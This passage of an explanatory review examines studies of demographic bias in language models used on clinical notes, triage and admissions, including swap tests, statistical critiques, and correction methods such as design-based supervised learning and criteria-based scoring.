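Names can instead create an apparent bias. Gemma 3, a Google model, seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the researchers might have reported a racial difference.

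### Exam questions with a race and sex added

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026) reported much less stable answers. Six models answered 150 questions from a medical licensing exam, first as written and then with each of six added openings, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The openings described White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the original question (20.3%).

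This figure is poor evidence of bias by race or sex. It compares answers to a question with and without an added opening, so the answer could change even if the model treated all six identities alike. It also combines all six openings, so it doesn't separate the effect of race from that of sex. The models answered with some randomness, and the paper doesn't report how often their answers to an unchanged question varied, although the researchers ran each question ten times. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question more than 20% of the time.

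The added openings also made some cases absurd. In one, a 45-year-old White male "presents with" a 25-year-old woman who has double vision. The model's answer changed for four of the six openings, but the text gives conflicting ages and sexes, so the change is weak evidence about the effect of race.

The rates for individual models don't match the overall rate of 20.3% either. They range from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM and average 36%. Each model contributed the same number of comparisons, so the average should equal the overall rate, and the two sets of figures must be counts of different things. The study does show that adding a sentence to an exam question can change a model's answer.

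### Word predictions in ClinicalBERT

ClinicalBERT is a 2019 language model trained on notes from a Boston hospital. It predicts a hidden word from the words around it, so researchers can see directly how a stated identity changes its predictions. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) inserted eight combinations of race and sex into 98 sentences from the hospital's notes, including one describing what a patient "became" when staff tried to move them. Soetan then compared the probability of words such as "agitated" with their probability for a White man.

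"Agitated", "requested", "agreed" and "declined" were less likely for Black men and Black women. "Agitated" was more likely for Hispanic and Asian men, and "confused" was less likely for Hispanic men and women. The only significant difference between White women and White men was that "refused" was less likely for women. "Refused" was also less likely for Black women, and "presented" was more likely, but neither word differed significantly for Black men.

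Most of these results are weak. Soetan lists 17 significant results and reports that all of them remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Two have a p-value of 0.050, which could remain significant only if the correction left out every nonsignificant test. Combining the paper's words and groups gives up to 119 tests. After correction for that many, only the three or four strongest results would remain significant, all of them lower probabilities of "requested" or "agreed" for Black patients.

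Soetan's main claim is that most of ClinicalBERT's bias comes from the model itself rather than from the notes, because 21 of 32 significant results go in the opposite direction from the word counts in the notes. But the tables list only 17 significant results, and the word counts seem to come from a tiny sample. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000 words, which is consistent with a sample of about 2,400 words in which "agitated" appears once.

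The comparison is also flawed because the counts cover notes about Black patients whether or not a sentence mentions race, while the test puts the word "Black" into the sentence. The counts and the test results could differ even if the model had learned its training text perfectly.

### Sex and psychiatric history in emergency triage

Swap tests have found clearer effects of sex in emergency triage, where staff rank patients by urgency. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an earlier study by Young and Matthews, five models ranked the urgency of the cases in 9,346 pairs based on real emergency visits. The cases in each pair differed in the patient's sex and first name. The researchers also ran the pairs with the name, sex and age removed. Removing these details should make the two texts nearly identical, so the flip rate in the third column is a rough measure of noise. The last column is calculated from the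 published flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate with identity removed | Flips to lower urgency for the woman, per flip to lower urgency for the man | Net difference against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
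| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

When the patient's identity was included, DeepSeek ranked the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man, but its flips were evenly split once the identity was removed. Its flip rate was almost the same in both cases, so the flip rate alone doesn't reveal this difference. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate but only a small net difference, in favor of women. The differences for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

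DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. Men tend to have heart attacks at younger ages, so some of this difference might be medically justified. The researchers did not check which version's ranking was right.

*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction. The researchers trained a model to imitate nurses' triage decisions in Bordeaux, then used another model to rewrite each record with the opposite sex. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to be ranked as less urgent. In data from Boston, the difference was 2.2 points. Both differences are statistically clear, but the researchers say they have not shown any effect on patients.

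This study also shows why a swap needs to be complete. When the researchers changed sex in both the record's sex field and the text, 8.4% of the Bordeaux rankings changed, compared with 31.9% when they changed only the field. A record that lists a man and then describes a woman is unlike anything in the training data, so an incomplete swap may mostly measure how the contradiction affects the model's output.

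The results for race are less consistent. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of race and sex in triage and, according to *EQUITRIAGE*, found preferences in specific clinical contexts. In another triage audit, cited by Young and Matthews, Jarrett and colleagues judged changes in priority by what later happened to the patients. They found that a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes, but race, language and insurance did not. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tests 32 background details of this kind, in positive and negative versions, and also reports biased rankings.

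These results may be compatible, because the studies used different models and a ranking can change with the patient's race without becoming harmful by Jarrett and colleagues' standard. A model that ignores stated race could still disadvantage a racial group if it gives lower priority to homeless patients and a larger share of that group's patients are homeless.

### Differences that a swap leaves in place

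A swap test shows only the effect of the stated identity, so it can miss much of the racial gap in a score such as the fatigue score. Replacing "Black" with "White" in a note doesn't change the note's length or its share of anger, certainty or insight words. Perplexity could change slightly because it depends on every word. A new word four times less likely than the old one would add 2 bits, or about 0.006 bits per word in a 328-word note. The fatigue score should therefore barely change, and the Black–White gap of 0.0112 would remain because the rest of the wording differs.

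Even a perfect swap test can give the opposite result from a comparison of averages. The table shows this for the two models from the made-up department described earlier, where group A's notes are more formulaic but workloads are equal.

| Model's inputs | Change in a note's score when the stated group changes from A to B | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0 | 0.04 |
| Wording and group | +0.042 | 0 |

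The model without the group passes the swap test but has a score gap. Adding the group removes the gap but makes the model fail the test, since its score for a formulaic note then rises from 0.583 to 0.625 when the stated group changes from A to B.

Removing the stated race or sex closes a gap only if the model was relying on it. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on the Boston data without any mention of sex, the difference between men's and women's average urgency levels fell from 0.033 to 0.0005. Removing race words would do little for the fatigue score, which hardly uses them. Other models may infer race from the rest of a note, as Adam and colleagues' models did from redacted notes.

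The rest of a note can also affect a model's treatment recommendations. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which stigmatizing language made models favor less aggressive care. The words of doubt that Beach and colleagues counted are too rare to have much effect on the racial gap in treatment. If a model were 20 percentage points less likely to recommend treatment whenever it read them, the resulting gap would be only about 0.08 percentage points. Subtler differences that appear in most notes could matter more, but changing only the stated race would leave those in place too.

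A swap test also doesn't measure the clinician's influence on the note. Changing "woman" to "man" doesn't show what the nurse would have asked a man or how she would have described him. Guerra-Adames and colleagues acknowledge that the patient's sex may have shaped the content they held fixed. If a model passes a swap test, its response to the stated identity probably isn't causing a score gap, but the clinician's writing, the patient's history or the way the model weighs other words still could be.

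## Methods for correcting the score or the comparison

A researcher who distrusts a gap in scores between groups of patients can keep the score and correct the comparison, or build a better score. Correcting the comparison gives a more accurate average for each group but leaves the score of any single note as unreliable as before. That is enough to study whether doctors are more fatigued with some patients than others, but a hospital that wants to pick out individual notes or doctors needs a better score.

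### Measuring the target in a random sample

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, correct a comparison by measuring the target directly in a random sample. They designed the method, called design-based supervised learning, for social scientists who use language models to label large collections of documents, but it works with any score. Each note gets a corrected value:

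$$\text{corrected value} = \text{score} + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(\text{measured value} - \text{score}).$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the note is in the sample and 0 if it is not, and $\pi$ is the probability of selecting it. A note outside the sample keeps its score. For a note in the sample, the formula adds the measured value minus the score, multiplied by $1/\pi$ because the note also represents notes that were not measured. If $\pi$ is 0.1, a note keeps its score nine times out of ten and gets ten times the correction otherwise, so on average its corrected value equals its measured value, however inaccurate the score is.

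Suppose two groups of patients have 1,000 notes each, and researchers measure the doctor's fatigue for 100 randomly chosen notes in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all notes | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average score, sampled notes | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Average measured fatigue, sampled notes | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Average corrected value, all notes | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

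In the sample, the score overstates fatigue by 0.04 for group A and is right on average for group B. Subtracting 0.04 from group A's overall average shrinks the gap from 0.05 to 0.01. The measured values alone give a gap of 0.03, because the sample happened to include high-scoring notes from group A and low-scoring ones from group B. The scores of the other 1,800 notes make it possible to adjust for that.

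The corrected values are meaningful only as averages. For example, a sampled note with a score of 0.60 and a measured value of 0.40 gets a corrected value of −1.40. The averages are also uncertain. If the score's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the corrected gap runs from about −0.045 to 0.065, so 100 measurements per group are too few to rule out the original gap of 0.05.

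Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 sets of documents. In one set, a language model judged whether each of 500 texts contained misinformation and was right 78% of the time. Its answers misstated the share of misinformation by 9 percentage points, and 95% intervals calculated from them contained the true share 0.6% of the time. With expert labels for 100 of the texts, the corrected estimates had almost no bias, and 96% of the intervals contained the true share.

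The 100 expert labels alone would have given an unbiased estimate, so the language model only improved precision. It reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points for misinformation, but only from 3.7 to 3.6 points for hate speech, where it was right 36% of the time.

### What this would require for fatigue

The method assumes that the researchers know each note's chance of selection, that this chance is above zero for every note, and that the measured values are correct. Nobody can go back and test the doctors who wrote the 2010–2012 notes, so a hospital would have to collect new notes and measurements together.

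The assumption about selection would fail if tired doctors skipped the test more often than rested doctors. Suppose tired doctors wrote 50% of the notes about group A and 40% of those about group B, but took the test half as often as rested doctors. The measured shares would then be 33% and 25%. Both are too low, and the gap between them is about 8 points instead of 10. The formula would carry this error into the result.

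The timing of the measurement matters even more. If the hospital tested each doctor's reaction time once, at the start of the shift, all the notes from that shift would have the same measured value, just as they have the same number of days worked. If Black and White patients see equally tired doctors, the gap in measured reaction time would be close to zero, and the correction would remove nearly all of the gap in the fatigue score. But this would not test the explanation that Hsu and colleagues favor, in which a doctor's engagement changes from one patient to the next.

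Testing doctors' reaction times right after each sampled visit would come closer to measuring their attention during the visit. But reaction time measures alertness, and an alert doctor can still pay little attention to a patient. Trained raters could instead judge the doctor's attention from recordings of the visits, but they could often tell the patient's race, and any bias in their ratings would pass into the corrected gap.

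The number of measurements needed depends on how well the score tracks fatigue. If notes are treated as independent, a study that used measurements alone would need about 1,100 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the Black–White gap in the fatigue score. In the one-number model described earlier, adding the score would reduce this to about 110 if shocks to the doctor dominate the notes, but only to about 870 if patient traits dominate. Correlating the score with measured fatigue in a pilot sample would show which case is closer to the truth.

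### When the measurements contain errors

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show that the standard method can fail when the measured values are wrong. They simulated 50,000 items and had two imperfect coders label a random tenth of them. The coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items, so their majority vote did not remove the errors. With these votes as the measured values, the standard method underestimated a regression slope of 1 by at least 0.4, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true value.

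Their solution adds a second random sample, in which an expert checks some of the coders' labels. The corrected value becomes

$$g + \frac{R}{\pi}(m - g) + \frac{RV}{\pi\rho}(A - m).$$

Here $g$ is a prediction from the score and other facts known for every item, and $m$ is a better prediction that also uses the coders' labels. $A$ is the expert's answer, $V$ is 1 if the expert checked the item, and $\rho$ is the probability that the expert checks a sampled item. The second term uses the coders' labels to correct the score, and the third uses the expert's answers to correct those labels.

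With this change, the estimates had almost no bias and about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. When the coders' labels were informative, the typical error was 10–17% lower than with the expert's answers alone. In the hardest simulation, which had poor coders and few expert checks, the coders' labels added almost nothing.

A fatigue study could use the same design for a yes-or-no target. Doctors would report whether they felt tired after a random sample of visits, and a random subset of them would also take a longer test. The researchers would have to use the longer test to check some cases where the quicker measures agree, since checking only disagreements would miss errors that the measures share. Any bias in the longer test would also bias the result.

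### Three imperfect measures instead of a direct one

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe a method that needs no direct measurement of the target if there are at least three imperfect measures of it. The target must fall into categories, such as tired and rested.

Three yes-or-no measures can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of notes with each pattern add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the share of notes by tired doctors and, for each measure, how often it flags a tired doctor and how often it flags a rested one. The seven numbers are just enough to solve for the error rates if the measures make their mistakes independently. The researchers must also be confident that one of the measures flags tired doctors more often than rested ones, because otherwise they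 could mistake one group for the other.

Once the error rates are known, the method converts each answer into a number that is right on average:

$$M = \frac{\text{flag} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}}.$$

If a measure flags 80% of tired doctors and 20% of rested ones, Egami and Shin recode a flag as 1.33 and no flag as −0.33, so that the values average 1 for tired doctors and 0 for rested ones. They then multiply the values from different measures in pairs and triples, and combine the products so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates mostly cancel.

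The assumption of independent mistakes is strong, although the method allows for shared mistakes that recorded features explain. If all the measures do worse on long notes, for example, the researchers can adjust for note length, but they cannot adjust for a shared cause they have not recorded.

Egami and Shin tested the method on 1,412 online complaints in China, using labels from three language models to study which complaints local officials passed on to their superiors. Experts had also labeled every complaint, so the researchers could compare the results with the answer based on expert labels. In repeated resamples, the method's 95% intervals contained that answer 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for intervals based on a single model's labels. Design-based supervised learning reached 98%, but it used 500 expert labels. The method may have fallen short of 95% partly because two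 of the three language models were versions of GPT-4, and related models tend to make the same mistakes.

This method would fail if researchers applied it to fatigue by simply asking three language models whether each note sounds tired. Suppose all three models flag the formulaic notes and no others. In the made-up department described earlier, 60% of group A's notes and 40% of group B's are formulaic. Because the models always agree, the method would estimate their error rates as zero and the gap in fatigue as 20 percentage points, even if the doctors were equally tired with both groups.

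It would be safer to use measures from different sources, such as the wording of the note, the doctor's own rating of tiredness and the speed of mouse clicks in the hospital's computer log. But a difficult patient might affect all three. With four or more measures, researchers can check whether the patterns fit the assumption that the mistakes are independent, and whether different sets of three give the same answer. Passing these checks doesn't prove the assumption. If it is in doubt, Egami and Shin recommend measuring the target directly in at least a small random sample. The estimate from the imperfect measures can then replace the score in the design-based formula, which stays valid even if the mistakes are related.

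### Leaving out a misleading feature

One way to correct the score itself is to drop a feature from the model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that a model trained on a proxy label should leave out a feature that, given the other features, is correlated in opposite directions with the label and the target.

The reason is visible in a step of their proof. Let $F$ be the other features, $T$ the target, and $S$ the prediction that uses both $F$ and the feature in question. Adding the feature changes the average squared error, measured against the target, by

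$$E[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid F)] - 2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(S, T \mid F)].$$

The first term is the variance the feature creates in predictions for people who are otherwise alike, and it is never negative. The second term measures the covariance between that variation and the target. If the feature moves predictions in the wrong direction, the covariance is negative and the error must rise. The error also rises if the covariance is positive but less than half of the variance, so a feature can increase the error even when both links have the same sign. Unlike the opposite-signs rule, this formula doesn't require the prediction to be linear in the feature.

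A fatigue model should probably leave out the time of day, as Hsu and colleagues did. Suppose night shifts are equally common in light and heavy weeks. When a doctor writes a formulaic note at night, the hour helps to explain the wording, so a model that includes the hour gives a lower estimate of how many days she had worked. But a doctor on a night shift is probably more tired, so this adjustment moves the score in the wrong direction. In the one-number model, the score therefore measures fatigue better without the time of day.

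Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the synthetic version of the 2019 health data. They trained two models to predict the next year's cost. The larger one used 150 features, covering demographics, current health and past spending, while the smaller one used only the 128 features about current health. They counted how many of each model's highest-ranked patients had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. For every program size they tried, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients.

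A hospital could therefore improve its choices without the 2019 study's remedy of changing the label. The result also supports Rode and Leida's untested suggestion that Milliman's cost models avoided a racial gap by leaving out past costs. However, the smaller model left out demographics as well as spending, so the result can't separate their effects. The researchers also dropped all 22 features together, so the result doesn't show that each one did harm.

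Developers usually have to guess how a feature relates to the target, and a wrong guess can deprive the model of useful information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies, to which they added simulated future offenses. Leaving out neighborhood improved the predictions if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The researchers suggest measuring the target for a small group of people, which may be enough to choose features even if the group is too small to train a model.

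If the label differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to the features, dropping features has no such benefit, because more information then improves the ideal prediction of both the label and the target.

### Gender in text embeddings

Choosing features is harder when the input is an embedding, because its numbers don't correspond to named features. Isley and colleagues studied this problem using 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy rather than clinical notes. Admissions officers had rated each applicant from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these ratings as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's ratings and lowering women's, with an average change of up to 2.5 points in each direction.

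One study turned each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings and trained a model to predict biased ratings. The model did not receive the applicant's gender, but a separate model could recover it from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%.

To measure bias, the researchers ran a swap test. A language model wrote a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and other cues such as fraternities and sororities. The bias is the average predicted rating of the male versions minus that of the female versions. Isley and colleagues prove that

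$$\text{bias} = \text{bias with the true ratings} + 2b \times 0.912,$$

where $b$ is the number of points added for men and subtracted for women. The figure 0.912 is how much the swap changes the estimated probability that an applicant is male, so the model reproduces about 91% of the bias in its labels. When $b$ was 2.5 and the program admitted the top 20%, almost no women got in.

More surprisingly, the model rated the male version of an application 0.67 points lower even with the true ratings, which had no added bias. The researchers think the embeddings missed some information that mattered to the admissions officers and was related to gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. A model that also had detailed information about grades, work and recommendations showed virtually no such bias, which supports this explanation.

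This part of the study is closest to the fatigue case, where the label also has no known bias by race. A model that lacks information about the patient's history may use wording related to race as a substitute. The comparison is loose because Isley and colleagues measured a response to changed gender cues, and changing the stated race in a note would barely affect the fatigue score.

### Removing gender from the text or the embeddings

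Isley and colleagues consider three common ways to remove this kind of bias. Redaction replaces names, pronouns and other cues with neutral ones. A model that reads only redacted text always passes the swap test, because both versions become the same document. But the researchers could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.2%, so a model trained on biased ratings could still learn to favor men. Redaction works only if the remaining text contains little information about the group. Adam and colleagues found that this was not true for race in nurses' notes.

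Orthogonalization changes the embedding until it is unrelated to gender. If this succeeds completely, any cutoff score selects the same share of men and women. Equal shares are fair only if the groups are equally qualified; otherwise, they penalize the better-qualified group. In the 2019 care program, equal selection rates would have given Black patients even fewer places, although they were sicker on average.

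Marginalization averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. It also guarantees a pass on the swap test, but using it assumes that the model's response to gender is unjustified. Here, the model trained on the true ratings favored women because gender was a proxy for qualifications missing from its inputs. Averaging removed this advantage without supplying the missing information, so the program would have admitted fewer women and a less academically prepared class than with the researchers' preferred method.

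### Scoring text on expert-defined criteria

Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to define 396 criteria: 335 for academic record, 39 for recommendation letters, 14 for essays and 8 for work history. None recorded gender. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series then scored every application on these criteria. The final model's only input was these scores, which the researchers call rubric embeddings.

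The criteria-based model showed almost no bias in the swap test at any level of added label bias. It also selected the most gender-balanced and most highly rated groups of applicants among the methods compared. It predicted the true ratings better than models that used the ordinary embeddings, although those models were better at predicting the biased ratings. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern, because if the criteria cover everything relevant to the true rating, the rest of the text can only help to predict the bias.

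The study tested that assumption under favorable conditions, because the admissions office whose officers gave the ground-truth ratings also helped write the criteria. If the list had left out an important criterion, the model would have ranked applicants less accurately, and a criterion related to gender could have substituted for the missing one.

Biased labels can also distort the weights on legitimate criteria. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service, which a model may learn to underweight if women do more of it and the ratings are biased against women. In their data, the share of women selected stayed stable even when the added bias was large, but that bias depended only on gender. Real evaluators might undervalue particular activities that women do more often, and that bias would be harder to avoid.

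### From applications to clinical notes

Criteria of this kind can work well with health records. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the records of 40 patients for each prediction task and write a list of what to extract. They tested the lists on 15 tasks, such as predicting readmission or a new diagnosis. With all the training data, predictions using the lists had an average AUC of 0.763, compared with 0.725 for a specialized model trained on the records of 2.57 million patients.

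Those records contained codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results rather than notes, and the main results concern accuracy. Demirel and colleagues suggest that experts could inspect such lists for the risk of bias between groups. Inspection would matter because their example lists include the patient's age and sex. A language model wrote the lists, whereas Isley and colleagues think the long discussions with admissions staff were essential.

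A clinical note comes largely from the clinician whose judgment may be in question. If a nurse misses a bruise on dark skin, a score based on a criterion about bruising will contain the same error. This is less of a problem for admissions applications, because most of the admissions criteria concern grades and courses, which come from many teachers over several years. Recommendation letters have a similar weakness, but they accounted for only a tenth of the criteria.

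Fatigue is even harder because experts have no agreed list of its signs in a note. They could instead list signs of careful work, such as recording when the pain began or explaining why a heart attack is unlikely. The resulting score would be easier to interpret than one based on perplexity. But a sprained ankle requires less explanation than chest pain, so the criteria would have to depend on the chief complaint. Even then, differences in illness among patients with the same complaint could produce a gap in scores between demographic groups.

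Leaving the patient's group out of the score's inputs can also do harm. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that race or sex sometimes helps predict medical risk, as ethnicity did for diabetes in the UK Biobank study.
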